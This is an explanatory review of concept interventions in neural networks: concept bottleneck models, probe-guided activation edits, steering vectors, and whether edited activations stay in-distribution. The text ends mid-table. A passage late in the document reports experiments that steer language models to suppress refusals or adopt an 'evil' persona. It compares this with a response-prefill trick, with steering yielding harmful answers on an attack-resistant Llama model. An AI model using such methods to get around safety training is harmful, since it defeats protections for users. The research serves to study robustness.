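# Keeping concept interventions in-distribution with learned embeddings and generative priors

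## Concept interventions and how they are carried out

A concept is a human-readable property of a neural network's input, which researchers usually label as present (1) or absent (0). A concept intervention changes the network's internal representation of a concept to match a chosen value, and the rest of the network recomputes the output from there.

A network might identify the species of a bird in a photograph by first predicting attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicting the species from those attributes. If it predicts red wings for a bird with black ones, it may get the species wrong. A person who can't name the species may still see that the wings are black, and she can overwrite the wing-colour prediction without retraining the network or changing the photograph. The second stage then runs again on the corrected attributes and may predict a different species.

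*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the raw input so that the concept itself changes. If someone repaints the wings in the photograph, the whole network processes the new image and computes its internal state as usual. But overwriting the prediction changes the internal state directly, and there may be no photograph that would have produced the new state.

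A concept intervention is a change to the model, not a claim about the world. For example, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting a model's value for knee swelling can improve its estimate of how severe the arthritis is, because the two are correlated, even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

### Concept bottleneck models

The two-stage bird classifier is a concept bottleneck model, or CBM. Its concept encoder g maps an input x to a vector of predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), with one number per concept. Its label predictor f maps that vector to the final label, ŷ = f(ĉ). *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes the form now common, in which each entry of ĉ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and f is linear.

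The input affects the label only through ĉ, hence the name "bottleneck". This makes corrections to ĉ effective. If f also received x through a side channel, that channel might carry information about wing colour, which f could still use after the wing-colour entry was overwritten.

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that pushes each neuron towards its concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as a final label. They used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and kept 112 of its 312 binary attributes. Because the crowdworkers' attribute labels were rather noisy, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label.

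Wing colour takes up several binary entries of ĉ, one for each colour. Setting "black wing" to 1 while leaving "red wing" at 1 describes a bird with two wing colours. Koh and colleagues therefore group the attributes that describe the same property and correct the whole group at once.

They compare three ways of training g and f:

- Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts from the input, and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. The two meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions.
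- Sequential training fits g first, and then fits f on the predictions that g makes.
- Joint training fits both at once, on the label loss plus a weighted concept loss. With a weight near zero the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts at all; with a very large weight it approaches sequential training.

How f is trained determines which edits it can handle, because there is little reason to trust a learned function far from its training inputs. An independently trained f is fitted only on exact zeros and ones. A full correction supplies these same values, so it suits this f well. The f is less suited to cases where nobody intervenes and it receives values like 0.7, which *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes as a mismatch between training and testing.

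Sequential and joint training turn the problem round. Here f learns from predictions, and it adapts to the mistakes in them. If g tends to report red wings on brown birds, f learns to discount red wings, and it will go on discounting them when a person supplies the correct value. *TRACE* (2026), a CBM for brain-tumour scans, treats this as a known failure: the corrected concepts are a shifted input for a label predictor that has adjusted to the uncorrected ones. (Mixing true values into training at random is one remedy, and a later section takes it up.)

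Matching the format of the training inputs is not enough to keep an intervention in-distribution. In the bird data, all photographs of a species share one concept vector, so an independently trained f is trained on at most 200 different vectors, out of the roughly 5 × 10³³ that 112 binary attributes allow. A person without the patience to correct every attribute will correct some and leave the others as predicted. f then receives a mixture of exact values and guesses that did not occur in training under any of the three schemes.

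Koh and colleagues also faced a small version of this report's main problem. In their sequential and joint bird classifiers, f takes logits, the unbounded scores that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities between 0 and 1. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so there is no finite value to copy in. They instead set the logit of an absent concept to the 5th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data, and the logit of a present concept to the 95th. This choice, which they call ad hoc, keeps each logit within the range that the network normally produces but does not prevent unusual combinations of logits.

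### Editing a network that has no bottleneck

Most networks have no neuron for a concept such as wing colour. A hidden layer produces an activation for each input, a vector of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a concept may be spread across all of them.

The standard tool for finding a concept in a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from them. A linear probe locates the concept as a direction in activation space (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). But Koh and colleagues pointed out that even with an accurate linear probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes.

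*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works on any trained network, given a small set of examples with concept labels. The method starts with z, the activation of a chosen layer on the given input.

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from z.
2. Choose the desired concept values c′, and search for an edited activation z′ that minimises

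   λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

3. Pass z′ to the remaining layers and take the new output.

In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter. The user corrects concepts such as "fierce" and "timid", the search finds an activation that matches the corrections, and the later layers output "grizzly bear".

The term L(q(z′), c′) is a concept loss, such as cross-entropy, that is small when the probe's output on the edited activation matches the values the user chose. The vector c′ covers all the concepts and keeps the probe's original predictions for those the user doesn't change, so the loss also penalises changes to those predictions. The term d(z, z′) is the distance between the original and edited activations, for which Laguna and colleagues mostly use Euclidean distance. The search starts at z′ = z and takes gradient steps on z′, with the network and the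 probe held fixed, until the steps become negligible or the search reaches a limit.

The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. A toy calculation shows how. Take a single concept, "black wings", and a linear probe with a weight vector w of length 1 and a sigmoid at the end. Use cross-entropy for L and, to keep the algebra short, squared distance for d. The probe currently gives black wings a probability of 12%, and the user asks for 1. Moving z′ at right angles to w would add distance without changing the probe's output, so the best z′ lies on the line z + t·w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

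t = (λ/2) · (1 − q(z′))

With λ = 0.8 the activation moves by about 0.34 and the probability rises only to 16%. With λ = 8 it moves by 2 and the probability reaches 50%. With λ = 80 it moves by about 4.2, for a probability of 90%. No finite λ gets all the way to 1. (The particular values mean nothing outside the example, since they depend on the length of w and the scale of the activations.)

These edits depend heavily on the probe. Laguna and colleagues warn that an edit is meaningful only if the activations correlate with the concepts and the probe predicts the concepts accurately; otherwise the edited activation and the resulting output are likely to be spurious. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe detects correlation, so it can predict a concept accurately from activations that the rest of the network never uses for that concept. An edit guided by such a probe may change the probe's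 prediction and have no other effect. Laguna and colleagues also fine-tune networks to respond better to these edits, a method covered later with the other training methods.

### Steering vectors

People who edit language models mostly skip the search and add a fixed vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer for one token (a word or piece of a word), v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets how hard to push along v or against it. This method relies on the assumption, stated explicitly in *VISPA* (2026), that a direction in activation space can approximate a high-level attribute. The idea is older than its use in language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites image-generation work from 2016 that shifted activations along a direction for smiles.

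Their own method for computing v is simple. They run the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one from the other. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to that layer's input while the model processes a new prompt. The method needs only one pair of prompts, but the difference also includes anything else that distinguishes those two prompts.

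Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduce that noise by averaging over many pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the answer letter that matches a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other ends with the letter for the opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at the answer letter:

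v = (1/N) · Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

where a(·) is the activation at the chosen layer and N is the number of pairs. Because the question is the same on both sides, its content largely cancels. The researchers then add v at every token position after the user's prompt, with a positive multiplier to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracts the average of one group of examples from the average of another and rescales the result to length 1, so that α alone determines the strength of the intervention. It also includes a run with α = 0 as a control.

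Steering is geometrically close to the probe edit, whose search also ended up moving z along a single direction in the toy example. However, the probe edit moves an activation further when the probe's output is far from the target and hardly at all when the target is already met, whereas steering adds the same αv to every h, even when the concept is already strongly present. The steering formula also has no target value, so researchers choose α by trying several values and looking at the outputs.

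Steering can go wrong in more than one way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that its effect varies considerably with the concept, the prompt template and the layer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steered activations almost surely leave the region where natural ones lie, a problem the next section covers.

### Validity, closeness and realism

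Researchers had already studied what makes a good edit to a model's input. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that receives a different decision, such as a rejected loan application with the income raised enough that the bank's model approves it. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package for producing these explanations, lists desirable properties of the altered input, including that it leads to the desired prediction, stays near the original and is realistic.

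The same ideas carry over to internal states. In what follows, "edited state" means the activation or bottleneck vector after an intervention.

Validity means that the edited state carries the concept value that the user asked for. (For counterfactual explanations, the word refers to the final prediction instead.) Checking this usually requires a probe, ideally a different one from the probe that guided the edit. *CF-OPT* (2024) notes that counterfactual explanations have a well-documented link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. A search against a probe could exploit the probe's weaknesses in much the same way.

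Closeness means a small distance between the edited state and the original. It matters because the original state also encodes everything else about the input, so a large edit meant to change the wings may also change the beak.

An edited state is realistic, or "in-distribution", if it resembles the states that the model produces on its training data without any intervention. Realism is the hardest of the three to define, and CF-OPT remarks that the counterfactual literature has not converged on a definition. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) defines it as high likelihood under the distribution that generated the data. *NICE* (2021) defines it as closeness to the data manifold, the lower-dimensional region near which real data lie, and mentions several practical proxies, including distance to the nearest training examples. These two definitions can disagree,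 since a point can lie exactly on the manifold in a part of it where data almost never fall. Terms also vary between papers, and *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses "validity" for roughly what is called realism here.

In the bird classifier, an edit can meet some of these demands and fail others. Setting "black wing" to 1 while leaving "red wing" at 1 gives a valid state close to the original, with only one entry changed, but no bird in the data looks like that. Replacing the entire concept vector with that of a typical crow gives a valid and realistic state, but it discards everything the network had predicted about this particular bird.

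The objective used by Laguna and colleagues has terms for validity and closeness but none for realism. They note that realism is sometimes desirable and suggest tuning λ when it is. A small λ helps indirectly, because a state that barely moves from a natural starting point is unlikely to become unnatural, but the edit then has little effect.

### Models of the distribution of activations

To require realism directly, you need a model of what natural activations look like. A generative prior is such a model used to correct or produce edited states. Later sections use three kinds of prior.

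An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses each activation into a shorter code, and a decoder network, which tries to reconstruct the activation from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction error on natural activations. Because the code can hold only limited information, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct vectors like those and tends to do badly on others. The error can therefore serve as a rough measure of realism, and it is another of the stand-ins that NICE mentions. Passing an edited state through the autoencoder pulls it towards the surface of vectors that the decoder can produce.

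A normalizing flow learns an invertible map T between natural activations and a simple distribution of the same dimension, usually a standard Gaussian. Since the map loses nothing, the probability density p of any activation z follows exactly from the density p₀ of the simple distribution:

log p(z) = log p₀(T(z)) + log |det J(z)|

where J is the matrix of T's partial derivatives and its determinant accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around z. One can thus score an edited state directly, or make the edit on the Gaussian side and map the result back.

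A diffusion model learns to estimate clean activations from natural activations with Gaussian noise added, at levels from slight to overwhelming. This amounts to learning the direction in which the density of noisy activations rises. The model can generate a new activation by starting from pure noise and denoising in many small steps. It can also repair an edited activation by adding a moderate amount of noise and denoising from there, though adding more noise is likely to remove more of the edit.

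## How an edited state leaves the distribution, and when this does harm

An edited state is in-distribution, as defined in the previous section, if it resembles the states that the model produces without intervention. This definition doesn't specify which of those states to compare it with. Researchers use the term in three ways, and an edit can be in-distribution in one sense but not in another.

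An edited state is typical overall if it falls where the model's natural states are common, regardless of what their inputs showed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies this standard to a language model, measuring how far steering pushes activations from the distribution of unsteered ones. However, an edit can meet this standard without changing anything. If a user asks the bird classifier for black wings and the activation still encodes red ones, the state counts as typical overall.

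An edited state is typical for the concept if it resembles the natural states of inputs that really have the requested concept values. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this definition, calling an edited state divergent if it lies outside the natural states of the intended class. Most people who correct a concept need this meaning, because they want to know what the model would have predicted had it recognised the black wings. It is also harder to check, because it requires natural examples with the requested combination of concepts, and there may be none if the combination is rare.

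An edited state is reachable if some actual input produces it exactly. A reachable state can be very atypical. For example, a photograph of television static produces a state far from those of almost all other photographs. A state can also be typical but unreachable. The midpoint between the activations for two nearly identical photographs is about as typical as either of them, but perhaps no photograph produces it.

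### Closeness does not ensure realism

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. Natural states are spread evenly around the circle of radius 1, and the concept is present when x is positive. The model has produced the state (−0.8, 0.6), so the concept is absent, and a user wants it present.

Adding the steering vector (2, 0) gives (1.2, 0.6). The edit is valid because x is now positive, but the new state is √(1.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.34 from the centre, while every natural state is exactly 1 from it. A shorter vector might have kept the state on the circle. The following table compares this edit with some alternatives from the same starting point.

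| Edit | Edited state | Distance moved | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.6) | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| Add the difference between the two class means, (1.27, 0) | (0.47, 0.6) | 1.27 | 0.24 |
| Make the smallest change that turns x positive | just past (0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Follow the circle until x turns positive | just past (0, 1) | 0.89 | 0 |
| Reflect the state across the y-axis | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.60 | 0 |

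The smallest valid edit lands farther from the circle than the crude one. A search that scores only validity and closeness would choose the smallest edit, even though moving 0.09 farther would reach a realistic state. Reflection moves the state twice as far as the smallest edit and keeps it perfectly realistic. For this starting point, reflection is the same as adding (1.6, 0), but adding that vector to most other points on the circle would take them off it. Adding the same vector to every activation generally has this problem.

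Something like this circle exists in real networks. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week around a loop, and that edits along a straight line between two days pass through the loop's interior and produce unnatural outputs.

Laguna and colleagues looked at how realism depends on λ, the weight their probe-guided search gives to the requested concept values. On a synthetic dataset, they plotted a batch of activations before and after editing, along the two directions in which the activations vary most. With λ = 0.2, most of the edited activations stayed among the originals, but with λ = 0.4, many lay outside.

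Doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 produced a visible shift, and the main experiments used 0.8, which the researchers chose as an average case without tuning. A plot of two directions can miss departures in all the others, so the lack of a visible shift at λ = 0.2 is weaker evidence than the shift at λ = 0.4. The dataset was small and artificial, and the same λ may behave differently on photographs or X-rays.

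The theory of steering in *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes that larger interventions push activations farther off the manifold on average, and that this reduces the model's capabilities. This is plausible for large pushes, but the circle is a counterexample for small ones. As the state moves right from (−0.8, 0.6), it leaves the circle, returns to it at (0.8, 0.6), and then leaves for good.

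### How often common edits leave the distribution

Another way to edit a network is activation patching, which copies part of an activation from a different input. Grant and colleagues prove that the edited state can still leave the distribution, even though, unlike with adding a vector, every number in it comes from a natural state.

A patch can push a state out of the distribution even when it combines two states of the same class and so involves no change of concept. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c, with one state at the right edge, c + (r, 0), and another at the top, c + (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives c + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or about 41% farther out than the edge.

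Their general theorem covers regions of any shape and dimension. Exchanging coordinates between states in a region always gives another state in the region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Any such combination can be built by starting from a state that has the first value and patching in the others one at a time. If every patch stays inside the region, the finished combination must be inside too. Among convex regions (those with no dents or holes), only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes meet this condition. To meet it, natural activations would have to lack correlations like the one between wing colour and beak shape.

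The theorem guarantees that some pairs of states produce a divergent patch, but it doesn't specify how many. If the states fill a disc evenly, a short calculation gives a share of 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9% of random pairs. The theorem can therefore hold even when most patches are not divergent.

To see what happens in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds a steering vector computed as a difference of averages, as in the previous section.
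- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and then reconstructs the activation from them.
- Boundless DAS, a form of distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation space after which certain coordinates should match a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. It then exchanges those coordinates between inputs.

Each edited activation had a natural counterpart that the edit should have reproduced. The researchers compared both groups with a sample of natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance between paired points when the two sets are matched to make that average as small as possible. With all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural sample than their counterparts were. The sparse autoencoder test didn't change any concept, so compression and reconstruction alone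 moved the activations.

Mean-difference patching and Boundless DAS both produced states that diverged from the natural distribution, even though both methods are known for steering the output accurately. Grant and colleagues add that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid or its findings wrong.

### When divergence is harmless and when it misleads

In the circle example, suppose that the later layers use only the sign of x. Then the unrealistic state (1.2, 0.6) and the natural state (0.8, 0.6) lead to the same output, so leaving the circle does no harm.

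Grant and colleagues generalise this with the behavioural null-space, the set of changes to an activation that never alter the output. If ψ is the function that the later layers compute and X is a set of activations, it is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

In the example, X would be the natural states with the concept present, and the overshoot (0.4, 0) is in the null-space. The researchers consider such divergence harmless to claims about what ψ does as a whole. It can still undermine a claim about a layer inside ψ, because a change may affect that layer but cancel out before reaching the output.

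The later layers could also contain a unit that computes x + y − 1.5 and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. On the circle, x + y is at most about 1.41, so the unit outputs zero for every natural state. At the edited state (1.2, 0.6), it outputs 0.3. Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a part of the network that is inactive for natural states but activated by an edit.

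Their own example shows how a hidden pathway can make a wrong explanation look right. A small network receives four numbers and passes them to three units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network predicts class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5 through units 1 and 2. The natural states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score zero. No natural state activates unit 3.

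The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which units 1 and 2 output zero and unit 3 outputs 0.5. The prediction flips to A, as the researcher hoped, but it does so through the one unit that has nothing to do with how the network recognises A. Anyone who checked only the prediction would count this as a success. (The same vector flips the second B state through unit 1, so a few spot checks might not reveal the problem.)

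Grant and colleagues then project the edited state onto the nearest mixture of natural A states. The flip disappears, and they conclude that divergence had caused it. This inference seems too quick, because the projection lands on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A states. That point isn't a natural state either, and the network gives it a score of zero. Moving the edited state all the way to either natural A state would have kept the prediction at A. Unit 3 certainly caused the original flip, but the flip also disappeared partly because of what the state was projected onto.

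A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number, v₄, that represents the context. Given the edited state, the network predicts A when v₄ is below 0.75 and C when it is above, although no natural state leads to C while v₄ is below 1. A researcher who tested the edit only at low values of v₄ would find nothing wrong, but a user might later run it with v₄ at 0.9. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

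They do propose an approximate test for harm:

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that lie nearest to the edited state, and fit a flat surface through them.
2. Project the edited state onto the surface, and call the leftover difference v.
3. Add v to many other natural states and run the later layers on each.
4. If no output changes by more than a chosen tolerance, classify the divergence as harmless.

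The test depends on the states in step 3, so, like any finite test, it can miss dormant changes.

There is some evidence that edits work less reliably when they diverge more from the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues trained 30 alignments on synthetic data and tested each on a group of classes left out of its training. Differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in how often the edits produced the intended output. However, the slope was modest. An increase of 0.01 in earth mover's distance went with a drop in accuracy of about a third of a percentage point. The runs also differed in their training loss (some used one that pulls edited states towards natural ones, which a later section explains) and in how tightly the classes were packed. Either difference could have affected both divergence and accuracy.

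### States that no prompt can produce

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove that a steered activation is almost surely not one the unsteered model would produce for any prompt. The map from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that some points in its target space are not the output for any input.

Intuitively, a model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so its natural activations at a given layer are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering shifts one of these points by a vector, and the result is extremely unlikely to land exactly on another.

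The proof fixes two prompts and defines g, a function of the model's weights, as the squared distance between the steered activation of one prompt and the natural activation of the other. g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights fall in such a set with probability zero. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights where g is above zero, and the proof constructs one for each way the two prompts can differ. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that even one pair matches is also zero.

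The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network's activation functions are real-analytic, which holds for GELU and tanh but not for ReLU.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The steering vector is a difference of means over at least two prompts on each side. The prompts do not all have the same length, and there is no position at which all prompts on one side share a token.
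- The arithmetic is exact. The proof does not cover quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid.

The proof doesn't strictly cover some common practices. Turner and colleagues' vector comes from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", which is too few. Chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same opening tokens, which seems to break the condition about shared tokens. A modified proof might well cover these cases, since the argument about isolated points doesn't depend on these conditions. The three authors also prove that if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the steered and natural activations almost surely differ at the next.

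The theorem does not show how far an unreachable state is from the nearest reachable one, though. Adding random noise of length 0.000001 to an activation would almost surely make it unreachable, but no one would expect the output to suffer. A state that no prompt produces can therefore still be typical in every respect that matters. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu leave the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones for future work.

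In their experiments, they steered three small language models with a vector that suppresses refusals and another that induces an "evil" persona, then searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations. The search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, where even the best candidate's activation was far from the target. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, the result was usually the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered response.

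They also tried a very different kind of prompt, which shows the model up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. Neither search could cover all prompts, so a closer match may exist. Still, for these vectors, the gap between steered and prompted activations appears to be much larger than the theorem requires.

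### Whether an unrealistic edit matters

Leaving the distribution may not matter if the edit works. On the same synthetic data where λ = 0.4 already moved many activations outside the natural distribution, Laguna and colleagues found that raising λ further, up to 3.2, made the interventions improve the final predictions more. Leaving the distribution was therefore reasonable in this case for someone who only wants more accurate labels.

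In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) showed Llama ten English words with Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the correct answer on the shuffled prompt by editing the last token's activation at one layer. They ran the same kind of test on Qwen, another language model, which had to put verbs into the past tense.

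The researchers compared each edit with the improvement from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. Copying the activation at that layer alone, which is as realistic as an edit can be, achieved less than 2% of this improvement in either model. A steering vector achieved 82% in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but it was 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Shrinking the vector to the natural length almost eliminated its effect.

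The experiments covered one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The models may naturally use information at other tokens or information that builds up over several layers. Even so, a rule against unnatural edits would have excluded every single-layer edit that worked well, including edits with three other vectors in Qwen that had the same length as the steering vector and worked at least as well.

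Whether leaving the distribution does harm depends on what someone claims on the basis of the edit, as Grant and colleagues also argue. "Adding this vector makes Llama translate into Spanish" is a claim about outputs, and the right way to test it is to look at outputs. Because the edit may cause dormant changes, the test should cover the contexts where people will use the vector. The experiment is evidence against a different claim, "This vector recreates the state in which Llama normally translates."

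A second experiment by Shih and colleagues gives an example of better support for such a claim. They trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, and found a small subspace of the activations that encodes one hidden bit of the state. After they flipped this bit, Qwen applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, against about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a fixed output. On the first version, a steering vector also produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. The two edits look similar if judged only by outputs, but the steering update was more than twice as large, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that encodes the bit.

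A safety claim can depend on whether any text prompt could produce the edited state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu compared steering with forcing the response to begin with "Here", a simple trick available to any user who controls the start of the response. On a version of Llama 3 8B specially trained to resist attacks on its internal states, the trick never produced a harmful answer, while steering did so for 91% of requests. That is a serious weakness if attackers can edit the model's activations. It doesn't show that they could get the same answers through a text prompt, though the failure of one trick doesn't rule this out.

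People who correct a concept usually want the output that the network would have produced had it got the concept right itself. Suppose a doctor tells an X-ray classifier that it missed a fracture. If the corrected activation resembles those of real scans with fractures, the new diagnosis draws on what the network learned from such scans. If it doesn't, the diagnosis may still be right, but the doctor has less reason to trust it for a patient whose true diagnosis is unknown.

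## Learned embeddings for a concept's presence and absence

To correct a concept such as "this bird has black wings" inside a network, someone has to choose a number or vector to give the label predictor f. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns to predict each concept from an internal representation, but it doesn't learn to map a concept's value back to a representation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this point formally: in a CBM, the distribution of the representation given the concept's value is undefined, so in practice people use percentiles from the training data.

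One way to supply the missing step is to model how the concepts' logits vary together. Another is to have the network produce one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and let the user choose between them.

### Choosing numbers for scalar concepts

Koh and colleagues suspected that interventions were disappointing partly because they used the 5th percentile for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. Corrections helped their sequential and joint bird classifiers less than the independent one, whose f takes exact zeros and ones. They then trained another joint model in which f takes probabilities instead of logits, so that a user can enter a 1 directly. Corrections worked better in this model, but without corrections it misclassified 22.4% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary joint model. The improvement fits their suspicion, although switching to probabilities also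 changed how the whole model trained.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also found that interventions generally help most after independent training and attributed this to the training mismatch described earlier.

Percentiles also treat each concept separately. Suppose a model's logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. When a user confirms that the body is yellow, the intervention sets the first logit to 2 but leaves the second at 0.

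Neither value looks odd by itself, since about 2% of draws exceed 2, and 0 is the average. To judge the pair, we need a distance that takes the correlation into account. The squared Mahalanobis distance does this. For logits a and b with these means and variances and correlation ρ, it is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the pair (2, 0), D² = 4 / 0.36 ≈ 11.1, and only about 0.4% of draws lie at least that far out. When the first logit is 2, the second averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Changing the second logit to 1.6, even though the user never mentioned it, makes the edited state more realistic, because D² falls to 1.44 / 0.36 = 4 and about 14% of draws lie at least that far out.

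### Moving correlated concepts together

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) builds this adjustment into the model. For each image, a stochastic CBM predicts a mean vector μ for the concept logits. It either learns one covariance matrix Σ for the whole dataset or predicts a different Σ for each image. It then samples binary concept values from this distribution, passes them to f, and averages the resulting predictions.

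When a user corrects a set of concepts S, the model gives their logits new values η_S and moves the mean of the remaining logits, R, to

μ_R + Σ_RS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (η_S − μ_S)

where Σ_RS is the block of Σ that relates the remaining concepts to the corrected ones, and Σ_SS is the block for the corrected ones alone. With one corrected concept and variances of 1, this is the calculation from the example, in which the second logit moves by 0.8 times as much as the first. f receives an exact 0 or 1 for each corrected concept, so the choice of η_S matters only through its effect on the others.

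Koh and colleagues' percentiles can fail here by lowering a concept's logit when the user confirms that the concept is present. Suppose the model already gives "yellow body" a logit of 3, and the 95th percentile in the training data is 2.5. When the user confirms that the body is yellow, the logit is set to 2.5, a drop of 0.5. The logit for "yellow crown" then falls by 0.4, so the model gives a yellow crown a lower probability after the user confirms the yellow body.

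Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore ask for two things. A correction should always make the corrected value more probable, and it should not be so large that the model's own predictions for the other concepts cease to matter. They choose η_S by solving a small optimisation problem:

1. Draw a confidence region around μ_S, which contains every η_S whose squared Mahalanobis distance from μ_S is below a threshold.
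2. Discard the part of the region in which any corrected logit has moved in the wrong direction.
3. From what remains, take the point that gives the user's values the highest probability.

At the 99% level, which they use, the threshold for a single concept is 6.63, so the concept's logit can move by at most √6.63 ≈ 2.58 standard deviations. In the example, the logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" rise from 0 to 2.58 and 2.06, which raises their probabilities from 50% to 93% and 89%.

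The region is centred on the model's prediction for the image, so the limit that keeps an edit plausible can also weaken the effect of a user's correction when the model is badly wrong. If the predicted logit for "yellow body" were −6 with the same variance, the largest permitted value would be about −3.4, a probability of only 3%. The label predictor would still receive a 1 for this concept, but the crown's logit would rise by the same 2.06 as before, however surprising the correction.

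Do the better-motivated values lead to better predictions? On the bird dataset, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the confidence region improved accuracy more than the percentiles did. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a broader comparison on the same dataset. Besides the two existing kinds of stochastic CBM, they tested a post-hoc version, which freezes a trained CBM and trains only an added module for the covariance. They compared four strategies:

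- The hard strategy sets the concept's probability to 0 or 1, or within a tiny margin of these values where the model needs a finite logit.
- The fixed percentile strategy sets the probability to 0.05 or 0.95.
- The empirical percentile strategy is Koh and colleagues' method.
- The confidence-region strategy is the one described above.

The scores below summarise how accurately each model predicts the species as a user corrects more concepts, starting with those whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve, scaled to a maximum of 1. Both post-hoc models in the table use a single covariance matrix for all images.

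| Strategy | CBM | Stochastic CBM, one Σ | Stochastic CBM, Σ per image | Post-hoc | Post-hoc, trained with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.9551 | 0.9671 | 0.9646 | 0.9680 | 0.9708 |
| Fixed percentile | 0.9513 | 0.9453 | 0.9653 | 0.9680 | 0.9708 |
| Empirical percentile | 0.9550 | 0.9570 | 0.9653 | 0.9665 | 0.9036 |
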